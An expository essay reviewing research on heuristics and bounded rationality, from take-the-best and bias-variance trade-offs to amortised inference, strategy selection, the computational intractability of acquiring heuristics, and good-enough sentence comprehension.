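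Knowing less can even make judgements more accurate. In a survey of 26 Chicago students, the German cities they recognised were larger than those they didn't in about 80 per cent of comparisons. A person who recognises half the cities but knows nothing else about them can pick the recognised city as the larger in about half the pairs and must guess in the rest, which gives 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 per cent correct. A person who recognises every city but knows nothing else about them must always guess and gets 50 per cent. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call this a less-is-more effect. It depends on people having heard more about large cities than small ones. Recognition would not help in judging which city has the older cathedral if fame and age were unrelated.

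The ranking of the cues and the regression weights both came from the cities in the test, so the contest measured how well each method summarised those cities, not how well it would predict new ones.

### Why a biased rule can predict better

Later tests separated fitting known cases from predicting new ones by setting each method up on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, report such tests on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Regression matched the known cases best, but take-the-best and tallying predicted new cases more accurately on average. Regression had overfitted the data, meaning its weights reflected accidents of the cases used to set them. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression and tallying.

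Statisticians explain overfitting by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and a prediction method's average prediction over all the data samples it might have received. Variance measures how much the method's predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is the unpredictability that no method can remove.

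Suppose an assistant must predict how many minutes it will take to check a report. Sales reports take 10 minutes on average and accident reports 12, but individual times vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, so the noise variance is 4² = 16. The assistant knows only how long past reports took. It can keep a separate average for each kind of report, or ignore the difference and use one overall average.

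With two past reports of each kind, the separate averages have no bias but a variance of 16 ÷ 2 = 8. The overall average is off by one minute for both kinds, which gives a squared bias of 1, but it uses all four reports, so its variance is 16 ÷ 4 = 4. Ignoring the difference therefore gives an error of 5 instead of 8, leaving out the noise, which affects both methods equally. With twenty reports of each kind, the errors are 1.4 for the overall average and 0.8 for the separate ones, so the assistant should take the difference into account. The two methods have the same error at eight reports of each kind.

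Gigerenzer and Brighton give a similar example using London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted those days better, but a fairly simple curve was best at predicting the other days. In an artificial case where they chose the true pattern, a curve too simple to reproduce it still predicted better than a highly flexible one.

Take-the-best keeps its variance low by ignoring the overlap between cues. A more careful version recalculates each cue's validity for the pairs that earlier cues have left undecided. This version fits known cases better but predicted worse in the city task. However, in one artificial environment where the cues were unrelated to one another, take-the-best predicted worse than the careful version because it had higher variance, even though it had no bias.

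No single rule will suit every environment, and Gigerenzer and Brighton describe the mind as an adaptive toolbox, a collection of specialised heuristics. Many of these have three parts: a rule for searching, a rule for stopping and a rule for deciding. Changing one part adapts the heuristic to a new situation. A person who doesn't know which cues are most valid can keep searching until two cues favour the same option, and a substantial proportion of people do this when a problem is new. A red deer stag sizing up a rival uses cues in the order they become available, starting with the rival's roar and ending with head-butting, which is dangerous. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) note in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* that researchers still dispute where people's heuristics come from.

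### Giving information less weight

Even when ignoring a cue works better than trusting it fully, giving it a little weight might work better still. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) make this argument mathematically in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They start with a regression and put a prior on its weights. The prior fixes which option each cue favours and makes weights near zero the most likely, with a spread of η. When η is small, the prior is strong and only a lot of data can shift it.

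As η approaches zero, the weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach one. Only the ratios affect which option is chosen, so the method becomes tallying, which simply counts cues. As η grows, the data increasingly determine the weights, and the method approaches ordinary regression. A second model has a prior that suppresses the overlap between cues. When that prior becomes infinitely strong and the model follows the cue with the strongest signal, it becomes take-the-best.

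Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to show that heuristics succeed. Priors of intermediate strength predicted best in every dataset. They did find less-is-more effects when they compared heuristics only with ordinary regression. In predicting which of two houses sold for more, for instance, take-the-best was more accurate than regression after 20 training comparisons but less accurate after 100. They conclude that regression fails on small samples because it gives the data too much weight, and that a suitable prior corrects this.

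The assistant with the reports can also compromise this way, by moving from the overall average part of the way towards the separate one. The table shows the expected squared error, excluding the noise, when the assistant moves the best possible distance.

| Past reports of each kind | Separate averages | Overall average | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
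| 20 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The best distance is 20 per cent of the way with two reports of each kind and about 70 per cent with twenty of each. But to work this out, the assistant needs a rough idea of how much the two kinds differ. Similarly, Parpart and colleagues found the best priors by trying a range of strengths, but an agent has to choose one before it sees the answers. They also leave open whether the brain can carry out the intermediate computations with reasonable resources.

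This result agrees with the proof that, for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, free computation never hurts on average. It undermines Gigerenzer and Brighton's stronger claim that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if thinking were free. The claim holds for some complex strategies, including ordinary regression on small samples, but not for the best ones. A heuristic can still be the best choice for an agent that lacks the resources to use a better strategy.

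### Answering an easier question

Tversky and Kahneman studied heuristics through the mistakes people make. In 2002 Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed that many of these mistakes come from attribute substitution, in which a person faced with a hard question answers an easier one without noticing the switch. In the best-known example, participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. She can't be more likely to be both, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Frederick argued that people judge how well each description resembles Linda and report the answer as a probability.

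Take-the-best, like judging probability by resemblance, substitutes one question for another. Its first step replaces "Which city is larger?" with "Which city have I heard of?" It looks more respectable because the person using it consults evidence relevant to the original question. The substitution works because larger cities tend to be more famous. Resemblance is often a reasonable guide to probability too, though it fails in cases such as the Linda problem.

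Gigerenzer's main complaint is that the explanations are too vague. Tversky and Kahneman used the term "representativeness" for judging probability by resemblance. Researchers have used it to explain why gamblers expect black after a run of reds, and why basketball fans expect a player who has just scored several times to score again. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that because the label fits opposite expectations, neither can show it to be wrong. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that researchers can measure how representative something seems, so they don't need to define representativeness in advance.

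A similar dispute concerns "availability", the idea that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but two-thirds of participants chose first place for most of them, supposedly because words are easier to recall by their first letter. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues later tested more letters and measured availability directly, by how quickly people thought of a word and how many they could list. Neither measure predicted people's judgments, which roughly followed the true frequencies but overestimated low ones and underestimated high ones. This is evidence against availability as an explanation of the letter task, but not against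 every use of the idea.

The camps also disagree about how to judge reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman compared people's answers with the laws of logic and probability, while Gigerenzer and his colleagues ask how often a heuristic succeeds in the environment where people use it. In *Rationality the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Todd (2008) distinguish their approach from both the study of cognitive illusions and theories of the best decision under constraints, such as the cost of information. Resource rationality is one such theory of constrained optimisation.

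Both camps accept that heuristics work well in some situations and badly in others, and neither thinks that people routinely carry out full Bayesian calculations. Much of their disagreement is therefore about emphasis. A heuristic with an excellent record can still produce an incoherent answer. Someone who bet on Linda being a feminist bank teller, when the same odds were available on her being a bank teller, would be making a mistake. Klaus Fiedler found in 1988 that far fewer people make the error when asked how many of a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Some of the original mistake may therefore lie in how people interpret the word "probable".

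### Simplifying the problem itself

An agent can also leave things out earlier, when it decides what the problem contains. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a simplified version of a task a construal. The agent makes its plan within the construal but carries it out in the real world, so the value of the construal is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

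Here c is the set of elements the agent keeps in mind, π_c is the best plan it can make with only those elements, U is how well that plan works in the full task, and |c| is the number of elements. Suppose each step of a route and each obstacle kept in mind subtracts one unit of value. If overlooking an obstacle would lead to a four-step detour, keeping it in mind has a net value of 4 − 1 = 3. Keeping in mind an obstacle that no sensible route passes has a net value of −1.

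Ho and colleagues asked 161 people to steer a dot through twelve on-screen mazes, each with a different set of seven obstacles, and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. People generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that the formula keeps than of those it drops. Because these ratings depend on people's accounts of their own attention, another experiment tested memory directly by showing two obstacles and asking which had been in the maze. In some of its mazes, obstacles far from the best route were important for choosing it, so closeness to the route alone couldn't explain why people remembered them. The formula predicted both how accurate and how confident people were, and it improved the predictions more than any of ten alternatives, which included simple visual cues.

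These results show that people tend to remember what was useful for planning, but they don't show that anyone computes the formula. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reports that nearness in space governs which parts of a maze people can use, and that people differ considerably in how attention affects them. Some of the simplification may therefore come from how vision works.

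An observer who overlooks these simplifications can misread what a person wants. If a manager always walks to a distant printer because she hasn't noticed the new one next door, a colleague may conclude that she prefers the distant one. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) tests this problem on a program that infers people's goals from their behaviour. In the hardest case, the program confidently reached a badly wrong conclusion when it assumed that the person understood the whole task, but it inferred the goals correctly once it allowed for the person's simplified concepts. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses a related method to estimate which details people tend to ignore. Its example is a driver who thinks only about the car they are overtaking and forgets the others on the road.

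### Paying for each bit

Counting elements treats each one as either kept or dropped, but an agent can also keep a blurred version. Christopher Sims introduced a theory of this kind to economics under the name of rational inattention. The agent chooses how precisely to track the world so as to minimise

𝔼[loss] + λ × I(X; Y)

where X is the true state of the world, Y is the agent's internal record of it, I(X; Y) is the number of bits of information that the record carries about the world, and λ is the price of a bit. For example, if two reports are equally likely, a mistake loses 10 units and a bit costs 3, a perfect record costs 3 in total and no record costs 5, but a record that is right 91 per cent of the time costs only about 2.6.

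This is because the last few percentage points of accuracy take a disproportionate amount of information. As with the priors of intermediate strength, the best policy is to use some of the information but not all of it. If each bit takes more resources, the agent should accept a less accurate record.

### Finding a good simplification

Both formulas specify what a good simplification achieves, but not how an agent could find one. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out a paradox: to score a simplified picture exactly, the agent must simulate the full task to learn how its plan would turn out, but the simplification was supposed to save that work.

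They propose that people build the picture while they plan. In their model, the agent begins with little more than the object it is moving and the goal. It imagines a step, looks at the actual scene just ahead of the imagined position, and adds any obstacle it finds. Obstacles that haven't mattered for some time may drop out of memory. If two routes look equally good but an obstacle further along blocks one of them, the formula always includes the obstacle, whereas this agent notices the obstacle only if it imagines taking that route.

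Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze experiments to compare the two accounts. In two of the experiments, obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them. The new model's predictions correlated with how often people uncovered each obstacle at 0.88 in one experiment and 0.95 in the other, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the formula. In a memory experiment, the two accounts performed almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. The mouse data are better evidence about how people form their picture of the maze, because they record the search while it happens.

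The model suits mazes because obstacles matter only when the dot comes near them, and because the whole scene stays in view. An assistant interpreting a manager's message has no such path to show which facts matter. The fact that settles the meaning may be in last month's minutes, even if nothing in the message points to them.

Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, argues more broadly that how an agent should represent a problem and which procedure it should use depend on each other. Davis objects that much research on resource rationality fixes the representation first and then looks for the best procedure to use on it. Suppose an observer wants to predict a shopper's next step. The observer could memorise the routes she usually takes. Prediction is then almost instant, but the observer needs a separate entry for every sequence of steps, and the entries are useless in another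 shop. The observer could instead represent what she wants to buy, which takes more computation but also helps to predict what she will do at an airport.

The best procedure then depends on how many items the shopper wants and how unusual the shopper's steps are. If the shopper wants four items and there are ten possibilities for each, an exact calculation has to consider 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. Each extra item multiplies that number by ten, but unusual steps don't make the calculation any harder. The observer could instead imagine shoppers at random until one takes the steps already seen. To get a single sample, this takes 50 attempts on average if those steps have a probability of 1 in 50, and a million if their probability is 1 in a million.

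Davis adds that most research counts computing time and neglects memory, the amount of experience needed to learn a representation, and how well it transfers to new tasks. His proposal is to score a representation r by the best procedure it allows, averaged over the tasks the agent expects:

EU(r) = Σ over t of P(t) × max over a of U(a, r, t)

where P(t) is the probability of meeting task t, and U(a, r, t) is the reward from using procedure a on representation r for that task, minus its cost. Memorised routes may win if the observer will only ever watch one shopper in one small shop, while a representation of her goals becomes more attractive as the range of tasks widens. An agent that tried to compute this score would face the same paradox on a larger scale.

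## How shortcuts are learned and chosen

Most questions an agent faces resemble questions it has answered before. An assistant who has handled a hundred messages from the same manager may know immediately which report she means, without weighing the possibilities as they did the first time. Computer scientists call this amortised inference. The agent does much of the work in advance by learning a direct mapping from questions to answers, which spreads the effort of learning over every later question.

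Suppose an assistant spends 10 units of effort working out each of a manager's requests from scratch. Learning to recognise what the manager means takes 200 units, but each request then takes only 1. Learning takes less total effort from the 23rd request onward, so it suits a permanent assistant better than one who is filling in for a week.

### Reusing an earlier answer

The simplest form of amortised inference is storing an answer and reusing it. Dasgupta (2019) points out in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* that a person who looks out of the same window every day sees a slightly different scene each time. If they worked out every scene from scratch, they would be no faster at the millionth look than at the first. But when people reuse answers, they may treat similar questions as the same, and a mistake in one answer can spread to later ones.

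Dasgupta, Eric Schulz, Noah Goodman and Samuel Gershman looked for mistakes that spread in this way in three experiments published in 2018. In the first, 84 people imagined that a friend was looking at a photo and had mentioned one object in it, such as a table. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the photo was to contain another object whose name starts with C. Some questions gave no examples, while others listed typical ones (a chair, a computer or a curtain) or unlikely ones (a cannon, a cow or a canoe), along with "any other object" starting with C. The examples don't change the right answer, but the average estimate was 50 without examples, 59 with typical ones and 31 with unlikely ones. Dasgupta's explanation is much like Lieder's explanation of anchoring, in that people start from the examples, imagine a few more objects and stop too soon.

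Each question was followed by a plain one, such as how likely the photo was to contain an object starting with C or R. The average estimate for this second question was 57 when the first had been plain but 46 when it had contained unlikely examples. Typical examples had a smaller effect, which appeared only in a more detailed analysis.

People might have given a low number just because their previous answer was low. To test this, the second experiment included pairs of questions with no letter in common, such as C followed by T or R. The two answers correlated at 0.41 when the questions shared a letter and at 0.15 when they didn't, so the influence of the previous number can't explain the whole effect.

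The second experiment also tested what people store by having them remember three digits during either the first or the second question. If people keep the objects they imagined, a distraction during the second question should strengthen the carry-over, because they will imagine fewer new objects to dilute the old ones. If they keep only their estimate, a distraction during the first question should strengthen it more, because the estimate will rest on fewer objects. The carry-over was larger when the distraction came during the first question (a standardised effect of 0.8, against 0.56 during the second). This supports the idea that people store only the estimate, which takes little memory but helps only when the new question contains the old one. The evidence is modest, since the influence of typical examples was about the same in both conditions.

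In the third experiment, the friend mentioned a different object before the second question. Typical examples still influenced the answer if the new object was similar to the old one, as with a sink and a counter, but had no detectable influence if the two were dissimilar, as with a sink and a sidewalk. People may therefore reuse answers selectively, although the difference between the two conditions fell just short of statistical significance. Dasgupta leaves open how people could tell that two questions have similar answers without first working out both.

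### Training a limited learner

A stored estimate helps with only a few later questions. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, propose that the brain also trains a general-purpose system that takes in any question and puts out probabilities for the possible answers. Training adjusts the system's settings, φ, to

φ* = argmin over φ of { Σ over q of P(q) × D(Q_φ ‖ P_q) }

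Here P(q) is how often question q comes up, P_q is the set of probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for that question, and Q_φ is the system's own set. D measures the mismatch between P_q and Q_φ. It is the sum over all hypotheses h of Q_φ(h) × log[Q_φ(h) ÷ P_q(h)], and it is zero when the two sets agree.

The learner can train without the exact answers, P_q(h), which are too hard to compute. The hard part of Bayes' rule is the denominator, which is the same for every hypothesis. The learner can therefore replace P_q(h) with the numerator, P(e | h) × P(h), which is easy to compute for any single hypothesis. This shifts the score for every possible answer by the same amount, so it doesn't change which answer is best.

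For the manager's message, the numerators were 0.18 for the accident report and 0.07 for the sales report. A learner that gives the accident report a probability of 50 per cent scores 1.49, one that gives it 90 per cent scores 1.48, and one that gives it 72 per cent scores 1.39, the lowest possible. The learner can therefore find the best probability by lowering its score, without being told the answer. If there are too many hypotheses to sum over, it can estimate the score from a few, drawn at random according to the probabilities it currently gives them.

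A system with limited capacity can't learn a separate answer to every question, so it has to use the same settings for many of them. Because the formula weights each question by how often it comes up, common questions influence those settings most. For example, suppose a learner can store only one number for two kinds of question, and the right answer is 0.9 for the kind that makes up 90 per cent of its questions and 0.3 for the other. If it minimises its average squared error, it will store 0.84, which is off by 0.06 on the common questions and by 0.54 on the rare ones. If both kinds were equally common, it would store 0.6 and be off by 0.3 on each.

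### Two opposite mistakes

This may explain why people misjudge probabilities in opposite ways. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards and his students told people about bags containing mostly red or mostly blue poker chips, drew chips from one, and asked which kind of bag it was. Suppose the two kinds are equally common and 70 per cent of the chips in each are its main colour. After three red chips in a row, the probability that the bag is mostly red is 93 per cent. People in such experiments moved their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call conservatism.

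Kahneman and Tversky found the reverse. They described Jack, a careful man who enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and asked participants how likely he was to be an engineer. One group learned that Jack came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that he came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The first group's average answer was 50 per cent, and the second's was 55 per cent. Bayes' rule requires a much larger gap. If 50 per cent is right with 30 engineers, about 84 per cent is right with 70. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect.

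Adding two exponents to Bayes' rule makes it possible to describe both mistakes:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h)^a × P(h)^b

If a and b are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. The agent gives too little weight to the evidence if a is less than 1, and to the prior probabilities if b is less than 1. An assistant that ignored how often "the report" had meant each report (b = 0) would be 86 per cent sure that the manager meant the accident report, instead of 72 per cent. One that halved the weight of the evidence (a = 0.5) would be only 51 per cent sure.

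Older explanations cover only part of this. Misjudging how much samples vary might well make people too cautious after many chips, but it doesn't explain why they are also too cautious after a single chip, when the experimenter has just told them the proportions. A dislike of extreme numbers can't explain why their caution changes between conditions with the same right answer. Judging by resemblance explains the answers about Jack but not those about the chips.

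Dasgupta and colleagues attribute both mistakes to the questions a person has met before. A learner with limited capacity relies most on whatever has best predicted the right answer. When Bayes' rule is written in log odds, the prior and the evidence add. Suppose that in past questions the prior's contribution had a standard deviation of 2 and the evidence's only 0.5, and that the two varied independently. A learner that could use only one of them would have a mean squared error of 0.5² = 0.25 if it ignored the evidence and 2² = 4 if it ignored the prior. It should therefore ignore the evidence, but it will then be too cautious when strong evidence arrives. If the evidence had varied more than the prior, the same learner would neglect base rates. A learner with slightly more capacity would use both but still underweight the less useful one.

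Dasgupta and colleagues simulated this with a small neural network, a program made of simple connected units whose connections change in training. In an experiment with people, the researchers could systematically control both kinds of mistake by changing the mix of questions. This is good evidence that recent questions affect how people weigh information. It is weaker evidence about the classic experiments, because nobody knows which questions those participants had seen before, and the poker-chip task and the task about Jack differed in many other ways.

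A learner of this kind should respond to a question's subject as well as its numbers. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) connects this to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument partly by whether its conclusion is believable. A procedure trained on familiar subjects might well have this bias, which would not arise if it applied the same formal rules to every subject.

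### Learning which strategy to use

An agent may also have several strategies and need to learn when to use each. Psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that, as Lieder and Griffiths observe, it is often hard to predict which one people will use in a new situation. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning*, model this choice as an estimate of the value of computation. For a problem with features f, the agent picks the strategy s with the highest value of

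predicted reward(s, f) − γ × predicted time(s, f)

where γ is the value of a unit of time. The predicted reward depends on how accurate the strategy has been on problems with similar features. After each use, the agent compares the result and the time taken with its predictions and corrects them.

For example, suppose an assistant can either take the newest file in a folder or read every file. The newest file is right 95 per cent of the time in folders with two files, and this rate falls steadily to 55 per cent in folders with six. Taking it requires 0.1 units of effort. Reading every file is right 99 per cent of the time and requires 0.5 units per file. A mistake loses 10 units. The table shows the average losses, including effort.

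| Files in the folder | Take the newest | Read every file |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 3.1 |

If half the folders have two files and half have six, taking the newest file loses 2.6 units on average and reading every file loses 2.1. An assistant that kept only an overall score for each strategy would learn to read every file. An assistant that chose a strategy based on the number of files would lose only 1.85 on average. It could also make a sensible choice for a folder with four files, without having seen one before, by assuming that success rates fall linearly as the number of files grows.

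Earlier models of learning from rewards resemble the assistant with overall scores. In *When to use which heuristic*, Lieder and Griffiths (2015) report that two such models can explain how people adapt when all problems are of one type. Their own model also explains how people adapt to a mixture of problems and switch strategies from one decision to the next.

The method works for computers as well as people. Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, used it to choose which sorting algorithm a computer should run on a given list, and it outperformed existing methods. They also taught people two ways of sorting by hand, one better for short or nearly sorted lists and the other for long, disordered ones. People quickly learned to choose between them, and their choices fitted the new model but not the older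 ones. In 2017 Lieder and Griffiths added four experiments that supported the model's distinctive predictions, and showed that the model could account for earlier findings on subjects from decision-making to arithmetic. For instance, children learning to add gradually move from counting to remembering the answer. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* treats this as learning a strategy more than learning facts.

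On this view, people use fallible heuristics but gradually learn to use them well, which partly supports both sides of the dispute between Gigerenzer and Kahneman. But this learning needs feedback. An assistant that is never told whether it sent the right report can learn how long each strategy takes but not how accurate each one is. Dasgupta notes that people readily answer questions for which there is no feedback, such as how likely it is that a new machine could turn a rose into a blackbird. Amortised inference can handle these questions because the learner checks its answers against its own beliefs about the world. If those beliefs are wrong, however, the learner will get faster at reaching wrong conclusions.

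### How a heuristic can emerge from training

Lieder and Griffiths's model chooses from a list of strategies that the researchers supply. Binz, Gershman and colleagues tried to explain where the strategies come from. They trained neural networks on many small tasks that involved judging which of two options scored higher on some quantity. Across these tasks, a network learned how to learn within each new one, which computer scientists call meta-learning. The training also penalised complexity, so a network did best with a method that was accurate and simple to describe.

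The networks learned two familiar heuristics without being programmed to use them. Networks given the cues' order of importance learned to decide by a single cue, much like take-the-best. Those given only which option each cue favoured learned to weight all the cues equally, like tallying. Those given neither learned to combine several cues with different weights. People's choices followed the same pattern in three experiments.

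The penalty favors simple rules because the network has less to store. Suppose each separate weight adds 1 unit to the penalty. Four cues with their own weights add 4 units, while four cues that share a weight add 1. Sharing saves 3 units, so the network should do it if the extra mistakes add only 2. Parpart and colleagues also derived take-the-best and tallying from a more general method, but they set the strength of the prior themselves, whereas these networks learned the heuristics through training.

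The result shows that training can produce good heuristics in some environments. Training may still fail in others, and there are mathematical reasons to doubt that any general method could succeed in all of them.

### The regress objection

An agent that uses heuristics because full analysis is too hard must still acquire those heuristics. If finding good ones is as hard as full analysis, the explanation is circular. Lieder and Griffiths usually answer that evolution, development and learning have already found them. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, test this answer by treating the evolution of heuristics as a computational problem.

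The problem specifies a set of situations S, what the agent perceives in each situation s, written p(s), and the actions it could take. A function m scores how good an action is in a given situation, from 0 to 1. There is also a class of possible minds, where each mind C is a rule for turning perceptions into actions and has a cost. The task is to find a mind in that class for which

(1 ÷ |S|) × Σ over s in S of m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v_min and cost(C) ≤ d_max

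where |S| is the number of situations. In other words, the mind's actions must be good enough on average, and the mind must not cost too much to run.

Different theories allow different classes of mind. For the adaptive toolbox, Rich and colleagues allow only minds that use a small part of the available information and choose quickly among simple heuristics. For resource rationality, costs differ between minds, so the limit d_max matters. They also consider massive modularity, the theory that the mind consists only of specialised parts, each with access to little information. Together the parts may use all the information, but there can be at most one part for every three situations, since otherwise the mind could be a list of what to do in each situation.

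The number of candidates may be enormous. Choosing which 20 of 100 cues to use allows about 5 × 10²⁰ combinations. That alone doesn't make the problem hard, because a clever method might skip nearly all of them. Rich and colleagues therefore start from a puzzle already known to be NP-hard. In this puzzle, a manager has a list of possible three-person teams and must decide whether some of them can be chosen so that every employee is on exactly one team. Rich and colleagues show how to translate any such puzzle efficiently into a problem of finding a suitable mind, which makes that problem NP-hard too.

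The translation works for all three theories. The minds they describe think quickly but are hard to find. A fourth kind, the classical mind that always maximises expected utility, is easy to find, because evolution would only have to supply a short, fixed program that tries every action in every possible situation and picks the best. But that program would take impossibly long to run. Rich and colleagues conclude that the three theories have moved the intractability from thinking to evolution without removing it.

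Gigerenzer and colleagues had objected to theories like resource rationality, arguing that each added constraint makes optimisation harder. The proof supports a similar objection to their own theory, since someone or something has to choose which heuristics go in the toolbox.

### How far the replies succeed

Rich and colleagues argue that finding the right heuristics by trial and error, through evolution or learning, doesn't avoid the difficulty of calculating them, because trial and error is also a computation. On the usual assumptions about computation, a random search can't reliably solve such problems efficiently, and adding culture or deliberate planning makes no difference. There also isn't enough time to try every design. If a mind had 100 yes-or-no design choices, a process that tested a trillion versions every second for four billion years would get through only a tenth of them.

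Trial and error can still work in particular cases. Ellman (1989), in *Integrated Analytic and Empirical Learning of Approximations for Intractable Theories*, describes a program called POLLYANNA that learned to play hearts, a card game in which players try to avoid winning points. The program started with the full rules, but using them to find the best move would have taken far too long. It simplified them by making false but convenient assumptions, such as that every possible value of an unknown is equally likely, and tested the resulting strategies on a teacher's examples. Some strategies matched rules of thumb that people use, such as getting rid of high cards. On a scheduling problem, the program found the rule of doing the job with the nearest deadline first. However, Ellman had already narrowed the search by choosing the kinds of assumption the program could make. The program shows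 that a learner can find good heuristics if something has narrowed its search in advance, but it doesn't explain what narrows the search for a mind.

Another reply is that a rule that takes little computation can choose among the heuristics. This stops the regress at the moment of decision. If each prediction is a weighted sum of features, an agent with five strategies and ten features needs only about a hundred multiplications to predict the accuracy and time of every strategy. But Rich and colleagues already allow the toolbox to contain such a rule. Their proof concerns how an agent acquires a toolbox, including the rule, that suits its environment. Lieder and Griffiths's experiments don't address that, because their model is given the strategies and the relevant features.

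Requiring heuristics to be only good enough doesn't generally help, because the proof also covers agents whose average score has to reach only a modest v_min. Dropping the demand for a method that works in every environment does help. For example, if one action is good enough in 60 per cent of situations and 60 per cent is all the agent needs, it can find that action by checking each action in turn.

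Defenders of heuristics sometimes say that the hard cases never arise in real life. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that this may be true but needs checking, and that anyone who relies on it has changed their theory. Under the new theory, the mind solves only an easier problem than the general one, and the theorist should specify that problem. Claims about learning should be equally specific, because a theory that people learn the best heuristic predicts different behaviour from a theory that they learn whichever heuristic their search method happens to reach.

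The proof therefore refutes the general claim that we can rely on evolution or learning to supply good shortcuts, but not the claim that they have done so in the environments where people live. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly" in some way that makes its usual tasks solvable. They think evolution probably did only part of the work and left minds able to set up their own strategies. Amortised inference fits this idea because a learning rule can be short and general, like the classical program, and experience can supply the rest. Amortised inference would still fail in an environment where no amount of practical experience led it to good settings.

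An explanation of how people acquire a particular heuristic must therefore show what makes it easy to find. Take-the-best is easy to find partly because a person can rank cues by validity by scoring each one separately. For the nine cues to a city's size, that means nine scores, even though there are 362,880 possible orders. In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's test, even a random order was almost as accurate as ranking by validity, so a person would almost certainly find a good order for those cues. But an assistant whose success depended on the right combination of 20 cues out of 100 might never find it.

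## Understanding sentences well enough

People probably practise understanding sentences more than any other kind of inference, and they have to do it quickly because the next sentence usually follows soon. In 2002 Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues proposed that people usually build a meaning that is only "good enough", with as much detail as they need for what they will do next, such as reply, nod or carry out a request. Psychologists had long assumed that, despite the time pressure, readers and listeners work out each sentence's full structure and either arrive at one accurate meaning or fail to understand it.

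*The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension* (Ferreira and Patson, 2007) illustrates the idea with the sentence "The singer saw the audience member with the binoculars." Either person could have the binoculars. A listener could work out that audience members need them more than singers do, but may never settle the question if nothing depends on the answer. This is satisficing, with the task setting the aspiration level. Relevance theory similarly holds that hearers weigh what they gain from a remark against the effort of interpreting it.

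In 2008, Benjamin Swets and colleagues tested whether the questions people expect affect how they read ambiguous sentences. Their participants read sentences about "the maid of the princess who scratched herself in public", in which either woman may have done the scratching. People read these sentences faster than versions with only one possible meaning, which suggests they weren't trying to choose between the two readings. The difference shrank when they expected questions about who did the scratching.

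### Mistakes that readers don't notice

Most people who hear the question "How many of each type of animal did Moses take on the ark?" answer "two", although it was Noah who took the animals. Most also overlook the mistake in "Where should the authorities bury the survivors?" Psychologists call these semantic illusions. According to Ferreira and Patson, people understand the first question well enough to recognise the story of the ark, but not deeply enough to notice the difference between Noah and Moses. Checking every name in every question would prevent the mistake, but few questions contain a wrong name, so most of that effort would be wasted.

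People can also end up believing something that the grammar of a sentence rules out. "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib" is a garden-path sentence, meaning that it first leads readers to the wrong structure. They assume Mary bathed the baby, then reach "played", which needs "the baby" as its subject. In the correct reading, Mary bathed herself while the baby played.

Researchers had mostly measured how long readers took to recover from such sentences. *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001) examined what readers believed afterwards. Most people answer "yes" to "Did Mary bathe the baby?" They seem to accept that the baby played in the crib while still believing that Mary bathed it.

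Ferreira and Patson say the experiments ruled out the possibility that these readers were only guessing, reasonably, that someone bathing near a baby had bathed the baby too. But some of the errors may arise because garden-path sentences are generally confusing. In 2022 Jan Chromý found that Czech readers made more mistakes after such sentences even on questions unrelated to the first misreading.

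### The first noun as the doer

People even misunderstand short sentences that are neither ambiguous nor misleading. After hearing "The dog was bitten by the man", a sizeable minority say the dog did the biting. Ferreira and Patson attribute this to a heuristic Thomas Bever described in 1970, in which people take the first noun in a sentence as the doer and the next as whoever or whatever the action affects. The rule works for active sentences such as "The man bit the dog" but fails for passive ones, which put the doer last.

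Ferreira tested the rule in 2003. In three experiments, college students listened to sentences and then named either the "do-er" or the "acted-on". The sentences were active or passive, and described either likely events or unlikely ones, such as a man biting a dog. The students were right about 93.5 per cent of active sentences and 81.5 per cent of passive ones, according to *Passives are not hard to interpret but hard to remember* (Paolazzi, Grillo and colleagues, 2019).

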